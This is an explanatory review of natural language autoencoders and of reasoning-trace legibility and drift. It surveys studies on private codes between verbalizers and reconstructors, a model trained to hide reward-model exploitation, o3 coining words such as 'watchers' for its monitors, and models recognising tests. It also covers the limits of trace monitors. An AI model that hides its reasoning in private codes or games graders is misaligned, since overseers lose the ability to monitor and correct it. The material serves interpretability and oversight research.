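The small drops did not grow during training, and the rewrites that caused them would have broken a code that depended on exact wording or on the order of the points. The two larger drops may have grown late in training, but the researchers don't count them as clear evidence of a code because those two rewrites remove information as well as the original wording. They conclude that there is little evidence of hidden information.

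Their interpretation is convincing for the summaries, which must leave things out, but less so for the coherence rewrites. Someone who reads that a passage names one king, and then that it names another, learns little about which king it names. If removing the contradiction lowers FVE a lot, the reconstructor was getting more from the two claims than their literal meaning provides. This could have a harmless explanation, because a verbalizer that can't determine which king the passage names could list both, and the reconstructor could output an activation somewhere in between. People could learn to read contradictions as lists of possibilities, but they would need to be told.

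The rewordings that reduce FVE only slightly can reveal codes in the form of a text, but a private change of meaning can survive them. Suppose a verbalizer and reconstructor have come to use "punk" for children. A French translation would still contain "punk", and a reconstructor that understands French could still take it to mean a child. Testing for such changes requires an independent reader. With such readers, Denamganaï found private conventions in one of two released verbalizer–reconstructor pairs, and Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found them in toy pairs. Dingeto also found that a released pair's score held up under paraphrase but depended on few of the specific claims in the text, so a stable score may only show that the gist is intact.

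A verbalizer could also score well by copying the passage, giving people readable, true text that explains nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some verbatim quotation, but the explanations are shorter than the passages, so complete copying is impossible. The risk depends on what the verbalizer receives. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that a version given activations from 12 consecutive tokens instead of one quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the passage, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor trained on just the last 12 tokens of the passage, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64. The full version reached about 0.8, so copying alone could account for much of its score.

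### Evidence that the explanations are useful

The couplet about the carrot is a test of whether the reconstructor still gives words their usual meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation to change the planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", along with the related words "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then added the difference between the activations reconstructed from the original and edited explanations to Opus's own activation at the line break. This worked about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

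The edit could have worked simply by making the word "mouse" more likely, but a second experiment reduces this worry. The researchers asked Opus for an odd number but included a scoring rule that rewarded even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applied the difference in the same way, Opus gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit mentioned no particular number. Šekrst and Geld reply that the change may have acted like a new instruction in the prompt, so it doesn't prove that the original state was a belief about rewards. On drift, the experiments show that the reconstructor had not given "mouse" or "penalty" a private meaning that would have spoiled the edit. However, they cover only a few words, and they test whether the reconstructor understood the explanation, not whether the explanation was true.

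The verbalizer has stronger support from a case where the researchers could check its output against other records. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations kept mentioning that language well before the answer began, which suggested that the model had taken the user for a foreign speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found that someone had translated prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

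Other claims can't be checked against such a record. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that explanations showed signs that Claude knew it was being tested for 26 per cent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but for less than 1 per cent of real conversations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic reduced these signs or left them unchanged. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that only registered artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern. The explanation "the model believes this is a test" could then be wrong about the belief but still help researchers find artificial prompts.

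The auditing task measured usefulness more directly. The target was a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, it had first learned from invented documents that the models which score AI answers have 52 known biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. It was then trained to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the target knew it was exploiting flaws in the scoring. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the explanations and less than 3 per cent without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

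The result shows that the text can help a model that was not trained with the verbalizer. It is weaker evidence that the text describes activations, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the target, had the invented documents in its weights, and might have supplied the motive from memory. The information would be useful to an auditor either way, but the success rate is not evidence that explanations are faithful when the verbalizer lacks that knowledge. The task also had no human readers.

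### Later versions

Chalnev independently developed a similar method and published it in March 2026, two months before Anthropic's paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it also combines a warm start, reinforcement learning and a KL penalty. Its warm start is different, however. According to Lek and colleagues, Chalnev's verbalizer first learned to answer questions about activations and predict nearby tokens, instead of imitating another model's guesses about what the target model was processing.

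Others have tried the explanations outside the setting they were trained for. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of models trained to conceal a secret word. Explanations of the difference revealed the word for most of the models.

Bazzani and Mossing asked whether longer training keeps making explanations more useful. They trained 12 verbalizers for Qwen3-8B, using four variants of the method, and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge most of the results. Results on every test improved sharply over the first 100 training steps. After that, the explanations kept improving at revealing secret words, but got worse at naming a plausible method by which Qwen had solved a mathematics problem and at indicating when a piece of prose was written. The reconstruction reward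 rose throughout. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the explanations lost details useful for auditing and gained details that help the reconstructor more. The explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and the earlier selection model predicts this kind of trade-off when space is short.

They also tried to reduce false claims by penalizing them in the reward. When the penalty applied throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, but apparently by becoming vague. For a notice about a Korean-language event at Cornell, the ordinary verbalizer had wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola, while the penalized one wrote "likely university setting involving students or program involvement". Rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones during only the last 50 steps worked better. It made claims about the passage substantially more accurate and raised the vagueness rating only from 3.2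 to 3.6. But a judge can check only claims about the passage and its likely continuation, so claims about the model's reasoning were neither rewarded nor penalized.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. They show that the usual reward depends only on the average of the activations that fit an explanation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. An explanation that narrows it down to east or west is informative, but those two directions average to zero, as all four do, so the reconstructor's best guess doesn't improve and the explanation earns no reward. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy leaves both east and north possible, the explanation "east or west" rules out north and earns a higher reward.

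The table compares the two rewards. Accuracy is how often a judge model could answer questions about the passage from the explanation alone. Unsupported claims include those that the passage contradicts.

| Target model | Reward | Accuracy | Unsupported claims | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Usual | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
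| Gemma-3-12B | Usual | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Usual | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Accuracy hardly changed, while unsupported claims and writing defects became less common for all three models. On a separate test of predicting whether the target would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, Flow-NLA did slightly worse for two of the models and slightly better for the third. Much of the clumsy and unsupported text therefore wasn't needed to make the explanations informative. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the runs may have contributed to the improvement. The new reward still doesn't check whether claims are true, and even with it, most of the claims the judge assessed had no support in the passage.

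## Independent audits of activation explanations

Anthropic released trained verbalizer–reconstructor pairs for four open models, from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.3-70B, so that outside researchers could test the explanations. When Lek and colleagues examined all four, a judge model that saw only the explanations correctly answered 79 to 86 per cent of questions about the original passages. But 76 to 93 per cent of the claims in the explanations contradicted the passage or had no support in it. Several audits have investigated how explanations with so many false or unsupported claims can reconstruct activations so well, and whether a private code is responsible.

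### Warm starts with altered text

The summaries Claude writes for the warm start are guesses, so one way to test the method is to make them worse. Zhang and Turner did this with Qwen2.5-7B, and Denamganaï cites their experiment as evidence that training for reconstruction doesn't select for truth.

The researchers first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably included it in its explanations. Reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 of about 780 iterations. Because the sentence never changed, it gave the reconstructor no information about the activation, and it used up part of a 150-token limit. In another run, Claude wrote a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves. The share of explanations that mentioned Carthage fell to 9 per cent after 100 iterations and 0.6 per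 cent after 200. Reinforcement learning is evidently good at removing text that doesn't help the reconstructor.

Zhang and Turner then asked Claude to identify the features that mattered in a passage and write only false statements related to them. They trained one pair on these false summaries and a control pair on ordinary ones. Claude Opus 4.8 rated the claims in the explanations of 1,000 new passages as plausible (true of the passage) or implausible. A plausible claim could still be wrong about what the model was computing.

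| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The pair that started with false summaries almost caught up in FVE, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were still implausible.

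In the control pair, the share of plausible claims fell by almost two thirds during reinforcement learning. The three open models that Lek and colleagues retrained also got worse, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly flat rate of false claims for Claude. Model size may partly explain the difference. Among the released pairs, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims was 93 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, 83 per cent for Gemma-3-12B, and 76 per cent for both Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Larger models tend to have fewer such claims at the end of training, though these figures don't show how the rate changed during training.

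The amount of data is a less likely reason. Zhang and Turner used 20,000 documents while Anthropic used 100,000 for the same model, but Lek and colleagues saw the same trend in runs that reconstructed about as well as the released pairs. The judges could also matter. Zhang and Turner told their judge to score nonsensical claims as zero, so it may have counted some of the decline in writing quality, which Anthropic also saw, as a decline in truth. Separating these causes would take runs that change one at a time.

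Zhang and Turner offer two hypotheses for why false text can reconstruct activations so well. One is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a few true words. Even when Claude wrote falsehoods, it almost always quoted the end of the passage correctly. For a passage about exercise machines that breaks off at "exer", both verbalizers invented most of the details but quoted "exer". A pair trained on only the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the final token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The other is that the false claims vary with the passage in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to use, much as a student model can pick up a preference from numbers its teacher generates.

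Changing one of the false claims should make the reconstruction worse if the reconstructor has learned a pattern in them, but should hardly affect it if the reconstructor relies only on a few true words.

### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto measured this effect for individual claims. The measure starts from the cosine between the activation *h* and its reconstruction *ĥ*, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The score of an explanation *z* is

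*r*(*z*) = (cos(*ĥ*, *h*) − *f*) / (1 − *f*),

where *f* is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations that don't belong together. A score of 0 is therefore chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then changes a single claim *c* and leaves the rest of the explanation alone, which gives a new text *z*′. The grounding of the claim is the resulting loss,

Δ*r*(*c*) = *r*(*z*) − *r*(*z*′),

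and Dingeto usually counts a claim as grounded if the loss is more than 0.05.

Suppose an explanation that names a dynasty and one of its kings scores 0.84. If changing only the dynasty lowers the score by 0.24, to 0.60, the claim about the dynasty is grounded. If changing only the king lowers the original score by just 0.01, to 0.83, the claim about the king is not grounded. Grounding shows which claims the reconstructor depends on, but not whether those or any other claims are true.

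Explanations from the released Qwen pair scored 0.84 on ordinary web text, but only about 2 per cent of 1,517 specific claims in them were grounded. The share was 4.2 per cent at a lower threshold of 0.02 and 1.6 per cent at a higher threshold of 0.10.

The 2 per cent is a lower bound, because the reconstructor responds weakly to single claims. In a control test, Dingeto appended statements to explanations and ranked the results by score, which recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. An explanation may also state a fact twice, so changing one mention leaves the other in place. Careless editing can instead inflate the figure. One editing model that Dingeto tried and rejected often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made grounding look about seven times as common.

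Paraphrased explanations kept 89 per cent of their score, and explanations with the words in random order kept 37 per cent. When Dingeto masked the content words, only 4 per cent was left. The reconstructor apparently relies on the general meaning of the text, which suggests that most of the false details in this pair's explanations are padding. The activation may also not contain many details. Linear probes, simple classifiers fitted directly to activations, recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general topic.

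Dingeto also tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward rose, but the audit found no increase in grounded claims. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted. When a judge instead chose the most truthful of five drafts, the share of false claims fell only from 75 to 69 per cent.

### Private codes in stories with known contents

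To look for codes, Dingeto built a setting where every claim can be definitively checked. A small target model was trained on 120,000 stories that followed a template with five blanks: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The verbalizer received an activation taken after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending, so the activation couldn't contain the last two. The warm start used correct descriptions of whole stories, and further training favoured explanations from which the activation could be reconstructed well.

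In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The verbalizer's explanation scored 0.94, although most of it was wrong.

| Claim in the explanation | True? | Loss when changed | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character is Mia | Yes | 0.01 | No |
| She is at the market | No | 0.10 | Yes |
| She carries a mirror | No | 0.11 | Yes |
| She paints | No | 0.14 | Yes |
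| She finds a shell | No | 0.00 | No |

Replacing "mirror" with another object lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.83. The reconstructor was using the word, although the story has no mirror.

False claims that the reconstruction depended on appeared in all five standard runs, three with these stories and two with stories about a marketplace. Where they occurred, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true ones by 30 to 80 percentage points. One code used a blank that the verbalizer could only guess at, because the activation could not contain the information needed to fill it. Giving the words in such a blank a private meaning loses no information, as with the spare word "fog" in the weather game.

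A false claim can be grounded without being part of a private code, as when the wrong king's name points to the right dynasty. Dingeto therefore trained an independent reader, a new reconstructor that had never seen the pair's explanations, and measured grounding again. In the blanks with codes, the grounded share fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent, while true claims stayed grounded.

The true claims help show whether the new reader is merely weaker, because a weaker reader would respond less to everything and true claims would lose their grounding too. With a private code, only the coded claims should lose their grounding, because the new reader can use "compass" in its ordinary sense but has never learned what this pair does with "mirror". One weakness of the test is that grounding depends on a threshold. If changing true claims caused larger losses than changing coded claims to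 begin with, a generally weaker reader could push only the coded claims below 0.05. Comparing the sizes of the losses would rule this out. Another reader that learned from different sentence patterns gave nearly the same figures, so the result didn't depend on how the independent reader's training text was worded.

This is clear evidence of drift. The warm start taught the verbalizer correct descriptions, and nothing in the later training rewarded secrecy. But each blank had only 6 to 20 possible words, and the pair handled little besides these blanks. It was therefore easy to give "mirror" a new meaning, as it was with "punk" in the translation game.

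### Training the target model to keep content readable

Dingeto's remedy changes the target model instead of the verbalizer. While the target is learning to predict text, small linear classifiers try to predict chosen content from its activations, and their error becomes part of the training loss:

*L* = *L*(text) + *w* · *L*(content),

where *w* sets how much the content counts. The target therefore learns to keep that content in a form that a simple classifier can decode.

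In the toy stories, this raised the target's prediction loss by only about 0.001 nats. New verbalizers then stated the chosen content correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared in any of the five runs. The explanation of Mia's story now included the forest and the compass, and changing either lowered the score by more than 0.3. True words may have become more useful to the reconstructor than any code. However, keeping only one blank decodable also prevented codes in the others, and Dingeto has no explanation for this.

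The benefit was smaller for Pythia-160M, which was trained on real text. The chosen content was mainly whether each of 64 common words had appeared in the last 64 tokens. Newly fitted probes could recover this from the activations almost perfectly, but when a new verbalizer named one of the words, it was right only 44 per cent of the time. For a target without the extra training, the figure was 6 per cent. The gap between grounded and true claims narrowed from 42 to 33 points, so some code-like wording probably remained.

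A probe that found as many of the words as the verbalizer did was right about 80 per cent of the time. Developers who have made content decodable would therefore do better to read it with a probe than to rely on the verbalizer's explanation. They also have to choose the content in advance and keep training the model to make it decodable. When Dingeto trained Pythia further without the classifiers, most of the improvement disappeared within 250 steps. Even content that is easy to decode may play no part in the model's behaviour.

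### Exchanging readers between released pairs

The released pairs produce much freer text than the toy ones. To see whether they also use private codes, Denamganaï swapped the reconstructors of the Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B pairs. The test used nearly 100 real conversations with chatbots. For each conversation, a language model wrote short, true accounts of what happened and up to eight altered versions of each account, with one or two details changed. The reconstructor turned the explanation and all the accounts into activations. Denamganaï ranked the accounts by how close their activations were to the explanation's, and the score was the share of altered versions that ranked below the true account.

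The wording of an account can give away that someone has edited it. Denamganaï therefore repeated the test with the explanation of a different conversation, called the result the floor, and reported

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor).

On the Qwen explanations, Qwen's own reconstructor gained 17.8 per cent and Gemma's gained 18.1 per cent, so training with the verbalizer gave Qwen's reconstructor no advantage. On the Gemma explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor did 12 points better than Qwen's, which suggests a private convention. But when Denamganaï paraphrased the true explanations, Gemma's reconstructor did 18 points worse than Qwen's, a reversal that Denamganaï could not explain. The evidence for a private convention in the Gemma pair is therefore mixed.

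Even the Qwen pair showed some dependence on exact wording. When an outside model paraphrased its explanations, the median paraphrase moved the reconstruction only 2 per cent of the way towards the one produced from an unrelated explanation. About one paraphrase in twenty moved it more than a quarter of the way, although a judge had found no change in meaning. A person couldn't tell from the text which explanations were this sensitive to wording, and an average would hide them.

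The explanations have a larger problem than codes. Denamganaï gave the same tests to an ordinary language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which read either the Qwen explanation or the conversation itself.

| What the model read | Gain at matching an account to its conversation | Gain at telling the true account from its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 73% | 12% |
| The conversation | 95% | 100% |

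Gemma's explanations gave a gain of about 26 per cent at finding the true account. In both cases the explanation was much more useful for identifying the conversation it belonged to than for determining what happened in it. The activation may partly explain the shortfall, since it came from a single token near the end. A linear probe on that activation had a gain of only 17 per cent.

Denamganaï also tested whether explanations reveal something that the conversation does not. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, and a separate run without the hint showed whether the hint had changed the answer. Linear probes on the activations could detect whether it had with moderate accuracy, but none of the 1,095 explanations mentioned a hint. The pair's own reconstructor should be able to use any code the pair shares, but it barely improved on its floor, so the information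 was probably missing from the explanations rather than hidden in them.

According to Denamganaï, Anurin has also tested explanations from one model's verbalizer on another model's reconstructor. They remained usable, but the switch caused a loss equal to 20 to 60 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning. Private conventions may explain some of this loss, but different models also represent the same text differently, and an overall score can't separate the two causes. Dingeto's method could separate them because it measures true and coded claims separately.

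### Words that only the activation could supply

The audits also provide good evidence that some of the text is informative when read in its ordinary sense. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied the four released verbalizers to twelve fine-tuned models. Each model had learned to hint at the word "moon", "ship" or "snow" without saying it. The verbalizers had been trained only on the original models.

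For each original model, Torrielli and colleagues compared the three fine-tuned versions at positions where the text was identical. The explanations named the word that the model was concealing at 12 to 25 per cent of these positions, and another version's word at no more than 2.8 per cent. Neither the text nor the verbalizer's memory could have supplied the right word, because both were the same for all three versions. In Anthropic's auditing task, the verbalizer might have produced the hidden motive from memory. This comparison removes that doubt, but only for a much simpler kind of secret.

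A person could understand these explanations without learning a code, since the concealed word appears in plain English. But most explanations leave the word out, so an auditor would have to read several. Torrielli and colleagues found that the layout of the chat is a good way to choose which ones to read. On three of their four datasets, which also covered lies and hidden instructions, explaining only the most promising 5 per cent of positions achieved about 96 per cent of the success rate of explaining every position.

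## Observations of reasoning traces in released models

A separate model reads feature descriptions and activation explanations, and developers can freeze it, replace it or compare it with an independent reader. A reasoning trace is read by the same model that writes it, so every training update changes both the writer and the reader. Training mostly rewards the final answer, and no one else has to understand the trace. But the model starts out fluent in English and already reasons well in it, so it has less to gain from a new code than the small agents did.

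*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes an early version of this training, a 2022 method called STaR. A model writes many traces, and the developer trains it on those that lead to correct answers. Developers of today's reasoning models use reinforcement learning for the same purpose on a much larger scale.

### What a reward for answers permits

Sullivan and Koller define the language drift of a model π as

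LD(π) = E[ KL( P(trace, answer | question) ‖ π(trace, answer | question) ) ],

where P describes what people would write and E is the average over questions. LD grows as the model becomes less likely to write what people would. They prove that a training run can reach any level of LD without ever losing reward, because the reward ignores the wording of the trace. Supervised training has a ceiling, because the model has to keep giving some probability to a fixed set of examples.

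Their other theorem, that limiting drift also limits the expected reward, is weaker than it sounds, because LD covers answers as well as traces. Suppose people get a question right 90 per cent of the time. A model writes exactly the traces that people write, but gives the wrong answer only once in a thousand attempts. Its LD is

0.9 · log(0.9/0.999) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.001) ≈ 0.37 nats.

The divergence would be 1.06 nats with one error in a million, and it grows without limit as errors disappear, though nobody reading the traces would notice any change. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answers alone can account for the divergence. They reply that human-style traces lead to wrong answers on problems too hard for people, so a model that wrote such traces and still answered correctly must be using the words differently. But the model could also be writing better arguments in ordinary English,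 which would count as drift by their definition without being harder to read.

They also trained three small models on school mathematics, five times with rewards for correct answers and five times on worked solutions. Other small models then read part of each trace, without the question, and guessed which answer the model that wrote it would give. For Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, the traces from reward training were harder to follow than those from training on worked solutions, but for Qwen2.5-1.5B there was almost no difference.

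Sullivan and Koller think this is because Qwen had less to learn. Before training, it solved about 61 per cent of the problems but often went on to invent further questions, so much of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama solved 8 per cent and Gemma 3 per cent, so they had to find new ways of working. With only three models, some other feature of Qwen could explain the result. Drift is also hard to tell from error in models this weak. One Llama trace mixes up the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, which could be a new use of words or an ordinary mistake.

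### DeepSeek-R1 and the cost of a single language

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero with rewards only for correct answers and the required format, and without example traces to imitate. Guo, Yang and colleagues report in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that the model's traces were hard to read and mixed languages. They attribute the mixing to the base model's training on several languages, mainly English and Chinese.

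For the version meant for users, R1, they began with a warm start on thousands of conversational examples. They then added a language-consistency reward to the reinforcement learning:

*R* = (words in the target language) / (all words in the trace).

A trace with 90 English words and 10 Chinese ones would therefore earn a reward of 0.9 if the question was in English. Guo and colleagues report that this reward caused a "slight degradation" in performance. Sullivan and Koller cite the loss as support for their theorem, but performance could also drop slightly if language mixing were nearly useless. Any second reward competes with the first, and this one may also have penalized ordinary bilingual habits the model learned from people. Sullivan and Koller note that bilingual people switch languages too, so it's unclear how much of the mixing counts as drift.

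The reward depends only on which language the words belong to, so a sentence that used "punk" for "child" would get the full reward. R1 also went through another round of supervised training, on about 800,000 examples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). R1-Zero therefore better shows how rewarding answers affects traces. R1 still sometimes mixes languages after all these steps, according to Nature Asia's summary of the published paper.

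### A survey of 14 models and its correction

The best-known evidence of illegible traces is *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025), which examined 14 models. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ (a Qwen reasoning model) often produced nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters in their traces, then returned to clear prose in the final answer. Claude models' traces were more legible. Larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones with the same kind of training, and harder questions made traces less legible.

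Jose tested R1 on 100 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond set, without the multiple-choice options, and collected three traces for each question. GPT-4o graded the traces for legibility, giving higher scores to less legible text.

To test whether the models were using the illegible text, Jose cut traces off at a legibility threshold and had the model answer from the part before the cut. Accuracy fell by 53 per cent. This suggests that the illegible text was useful, but the cut also removed any clear reasoning that came after it. Cutting equally long, legible traces at the same points would show how much of the loss comes from having less text.

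The results for R1 have a more serious problem. Many companies host R1 because it is an open model, and Jose used a host called Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist ran the same code with a different host, Novita.

| R1 on 100 science questions | Targon (Jose) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
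| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace in the rerun scored above 5, whereas about a fifth of the Targon traces had scored 7 or more. On the questions with the least legible Targon traces, R1 was wrong 78 per cent of the time on Targon and 48 per cent on Novita. The gibberish is more likely to have come from a fault in how Targon ran the model than to have been a private code that helped R1 reason, because such a code should have made R1 more accurate on the host that produced more of it.

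Jose agreed that bad hosting had contaminated the results, and added that the grader had given some traces high illegibility scores when they were merely hard to follow. He also pointed out that illegible text could be worse than clear reasoning but better than nothing, in which case a monitor would still miss something the model uses. When he generated 100 answers to each of 100 questions, legibility had little overall correlation with correctness, though it seemed to help on some questions and hurt on others. The rerun didn't include R1-Zero or QwQ. Jose thinks the QwQ results depend less on the host, but he isn't confident.

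### Whether a model can grade legibility for people

Emmons and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about R1. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A legibility score of 2 means some parts make no sense or languages are mixed. They chose problems hard enough that a model should need its trace to solve them, and graded only correct solutions so that confusion wouldn't be mistaken for illegibility.

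R1 scored 99.2% of the maximum for legibility and 98.1% for coverage. The other four models, from Google, OpenAI and Qwen, scored between 97.3% and 99.9% for legibility. No trace received a raw score below 2. The lower scores mostly went to repetitive or convoluted reasoning, although R1 occasionally switched to Chinese.

Emmons and colleagues chose only correct solutions, which explains part of the difference from Jose's results, since 42 of his 60 least legible R1 traces ended in wrong answers. But the other 18 would have stood out in a sample like theirs, so the hosting fault probably explains more of the difference.

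To test whether Gemini judges legibility as a person would, Emmons and colleagues damaged clear traces. They encoded some in Base64 or Rot13, two standard ways of scrambling text, and rewrote others with random words, in an invented language, or in a language that changed every few words. The legibility scores fell to between 0 and 50 per cent. A large model can often decode Rot13, so the grader seems able to mark down text that a person couldn't read, even when it could read the text itself.

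However, the damage in these tests was obvious, and Emmons and colleagues also refined the grader's instructions on altered versions of a single chemistry solution until the scores came out as expected. The tests show that the grader can detect gibberish, but not that its scores would match people's judgments of long, technical traces, where a person might get lost and a model might not. Jose's experience with GPT-4o suggests that graders can also make the opposite error, since that one was too harsh on difficult but readable text. Emmons and colleagues warn that their scores may overestimate how easy models are to monitor, because real traces could go wrong in ways they didn't simulate. Checking the scores directly would require people to read the traces.

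A legibility grader is also unsuited to finding words that have changed their meaning. Its rubric measures whether someone can follow the text, so a trace that uses a familiar word in an unfamiliar sense may get full marks.

### The vocabulary of o3

Traces from OpenAI's model o3 show both obvious and subtle changes. Some contain strings such as "But vantage illusions parted", often repeating the same few words many times. 1a3orn (2025) notes in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* that "marinade" appears 8,344 times as often in o3's traces on science problems as in ordinary human text.

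Other words in o3's reasoning look normal but take on a particular meaning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI studied o3 at several stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early on. As training went on, o3 used them more, and increasingly used them to refer to whatever might be monitoring or grading it from outside the scenario it had been given. The researchers found these words only through extensive manual review, whereas "illusions" and "overshadows" were easy to spot.

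This is semantic drift in a large released model. It resembles "punk", though the new meanings stay closer to the old ones. Most people could guess that "watchers" are monitors, but "scoreboard" is more likely to mislead, particularly in a trace about a game. The evaluation group METR noted that GPT-5 sometimes recognized a test but wrongly attributed it to another organization, such as the AI safety group Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that the model may not be mistaking the source, because it seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluations.

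The subtle changes in the meanings of words and the repetitive strings may have different causes. The strings are much rarer in the few transcripts that OpenAI has released from before o3's safety training than in those from the finished model. Apparently, reinforcement learning for capability changed the meanings of words, and later training produced most of the repetitive strings.

Newer models have also used unusual language. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that 0.55 per cent of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016 per cent for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in their English sentences. Sullivan and Koller give "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" as an example of a style that users call "Claudish". The sentence is awkward, but a programmer would understand that only owners can merge.

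Claude's relatively clear traces are hard to interpret as evidence about drift. Anthropic has said that it trained the traces of earlier Claude models directly, and that later models began with supervised training on those traces. The clarity of Claude's traces therefore doesn't show what traces would look like if training had rewarded only the answers.

None of these surveys covers the strongest models of late 2026. Outsiders would have trouble extending them, because most companies now show users a summary instead of the trace. Roytburg and colleagues left out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash for this reason. A readable summary reveals little about how the trace itself is worded.

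### How much weaker models gain from a trace

Roytburg and colleagues avoid the grading problem by testing whether a weaker model can use a trace. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. Their main measure, described earlier, is the average accuracy of weak models given progressively more of a trace. The weak models were Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, and the traces all came from problems the strong models had solved.

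A second measure shows whether the help arrives gradually. Divide each trace into 50 equal parts, and let *h*(*x*) be the share of traces for which the weak model first answers correctly after part *x*. The measure is

−Σₓ *h*(*x*) · log *h*(*x*) / log 50.

The measure is 0 if the weak model always first succeeds at the same point, for instance because every trace starts with the answer, and 1 if its first success is equally likely at every point.

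More accurate models tended to write less useful traces. The rank correlation was −0.39, and adjusting for length hardly changed it. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81 per cent, but ranked eleventh for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1, which tied for the third-highest accuracy, were large exceptions, ranking first and third for usefulness. A strong model can therefore write traces that weaker ones can use, though these two models did so at great length.

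QwQ ranked fourth, which is surprising because Jose had found its traces illegible. Its traces may have been clearer in this study, or the weak models may have used text that GPT-4o marked down. The two studies don't provide enough evidence to distinguish these possibilities, because Roytburg and colleagues did not test people.

The usefulness of a model's traces also predicted how well weak models could monitor it. When Roytburg and colleagues inserted errors into mathematics traces, a larger share of Phi-3-Mini's alarms were correct for models with more useful traces (rank correlation 0.90). On science questions, the relationship disappeared after an adjustment for length. Checking a scientific claim often takes knowledge that a small model lacks, even when the trace states the claim clearly.

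Roytburg and colleagues tested three ordinary reward models, which score responses during training, and found that they did not favour useful traces. On 1,761 problems that all 12 models had solved, the correlation between reward and usefulness for individual traces was between −0.09 and +0.02. Two of the reward models had seemed to disfavour useful traces when the sample included wrong answers, but that was because the more accurate models wrote less useful traces. Adding such a reward model to training would therefore do little to counter drift. Developers would have to reward legibility explicitly, for example by rewarding solutions a weaker model can check.

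### Why traces become strange

Researchers have proposed several explanations for strange text in traces. The main ones imply different results if someone deletes it or rewrites it in plain English before the model continues.

| Explanation | Accuracy after deletion | Accuracy after rewriting | Other evidence in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful compressed code | Falls a lot | Falls, or the trace must be much longer | Word frequencies follow the pattern found in human languages |
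| Leftovers with no function | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | The strange words have little effect on later reasoning |
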